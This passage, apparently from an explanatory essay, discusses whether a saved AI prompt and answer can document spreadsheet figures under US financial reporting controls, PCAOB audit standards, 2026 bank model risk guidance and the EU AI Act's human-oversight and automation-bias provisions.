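These are predictions, and the paper does not present a public failure caused by AI authorship. People have also inherited workbooks from absent colleagues for decades, many with no explanation at all. Few people bother to write notes on every formula, but a model can do it in a few seconds. These notes would help a successor follow the calculation, but they can't record a business decision that the manager never made or never told the model about. The manager has to add that herself, with a line such as "Net of refunds, excluding North-East, as agreed with the sales director in July."

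### Financial reporting

Few rules explicitly require a company to keep a formula. The requirements depend on who is using the figure and for what purpose.

Public companies in the United States must maintain internal control over financial reporting, and their managers must assess it every year. JPMorgan Chase's *2012 Annual Report* describes this control as a process for providing "reasonable assurance" that financial reports are reliable. The report makes management responsible for the process, so a company can't pass that responsibility to the supplier of its AI model. These duties do not normally apply to a small private firm like the one in the North example.

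Auditors of these companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator. When an auditor relies on information that the company produced, the standards require her to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. She must also document her work well enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what she did and concluded.

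A saved prompt and answer would be weak evidence under these standards. They show what an employee asked and what the model replied, but not that the reply is accurate or includes every transaction. The company could still use the figure if somebody recalculated it from the ledger and kept the recalculation. An auditor could also recalculate it herself. This is easy for a sales total, but for a complicated estimate she would need to see the method and its assumptions, and a readable formula or script would save a lot of work.

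### Model risk in banks

Banks have separate guidance for the models they use to measure risk and make decisions. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter, more flexible text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. It also excludes generative AI and agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and tells banks to choose their own suitable controls for them.

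The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the guidance can also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. Neither version is enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

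This guidance therefore sets no standard for the saved prompt and answer when a bank employee asks a chatbot for a figure. It does cover a value-at-risk model like JPMorgan's, which falls within the definition because it applies statistical theory. If an employee had an AI model write the formulas for one, the guidance would seem to cover the finished spreadsheet, even though it doesn't cover the AI model. For models it covers, the guidance recommends that independent experts challenge them critically and that the bank assess and document their design, assumptions and choice of data. Experts could do little of this with only a prompt and a number.

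The guidance does recognize that a bank may have to work without seeing a method, because suppliers often keep their code secret. In that case, it recommends learning what one can about the product's design and comparing its results with what actually happens. That comparison is possible for a forecast of loan losses, but not for a figure that no later event will test.

The rules may change again. In April the OCC said the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

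### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these texts that names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Organizations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

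The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not totalling a manager's quarterly sales. If she asked an AI tool to rank applicants in a workbook, these duties could apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit. Employers and lenders will need to check which date now applies to their system.

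Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what people can do while they use a system, so a saved prompt and answer would not satisfy it. Under the Act's separate rules on records, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and organizations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Such a log could help an investigator establish when the system ranked an applicant, but it may not show how the system weighed her qualifications. The requirement to make people aware of automation bias may also achieve less than its drafters hoped, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent it. An employer would do better to give the reviewer a readable list of the criteria and enough time to check some of the applications herself.
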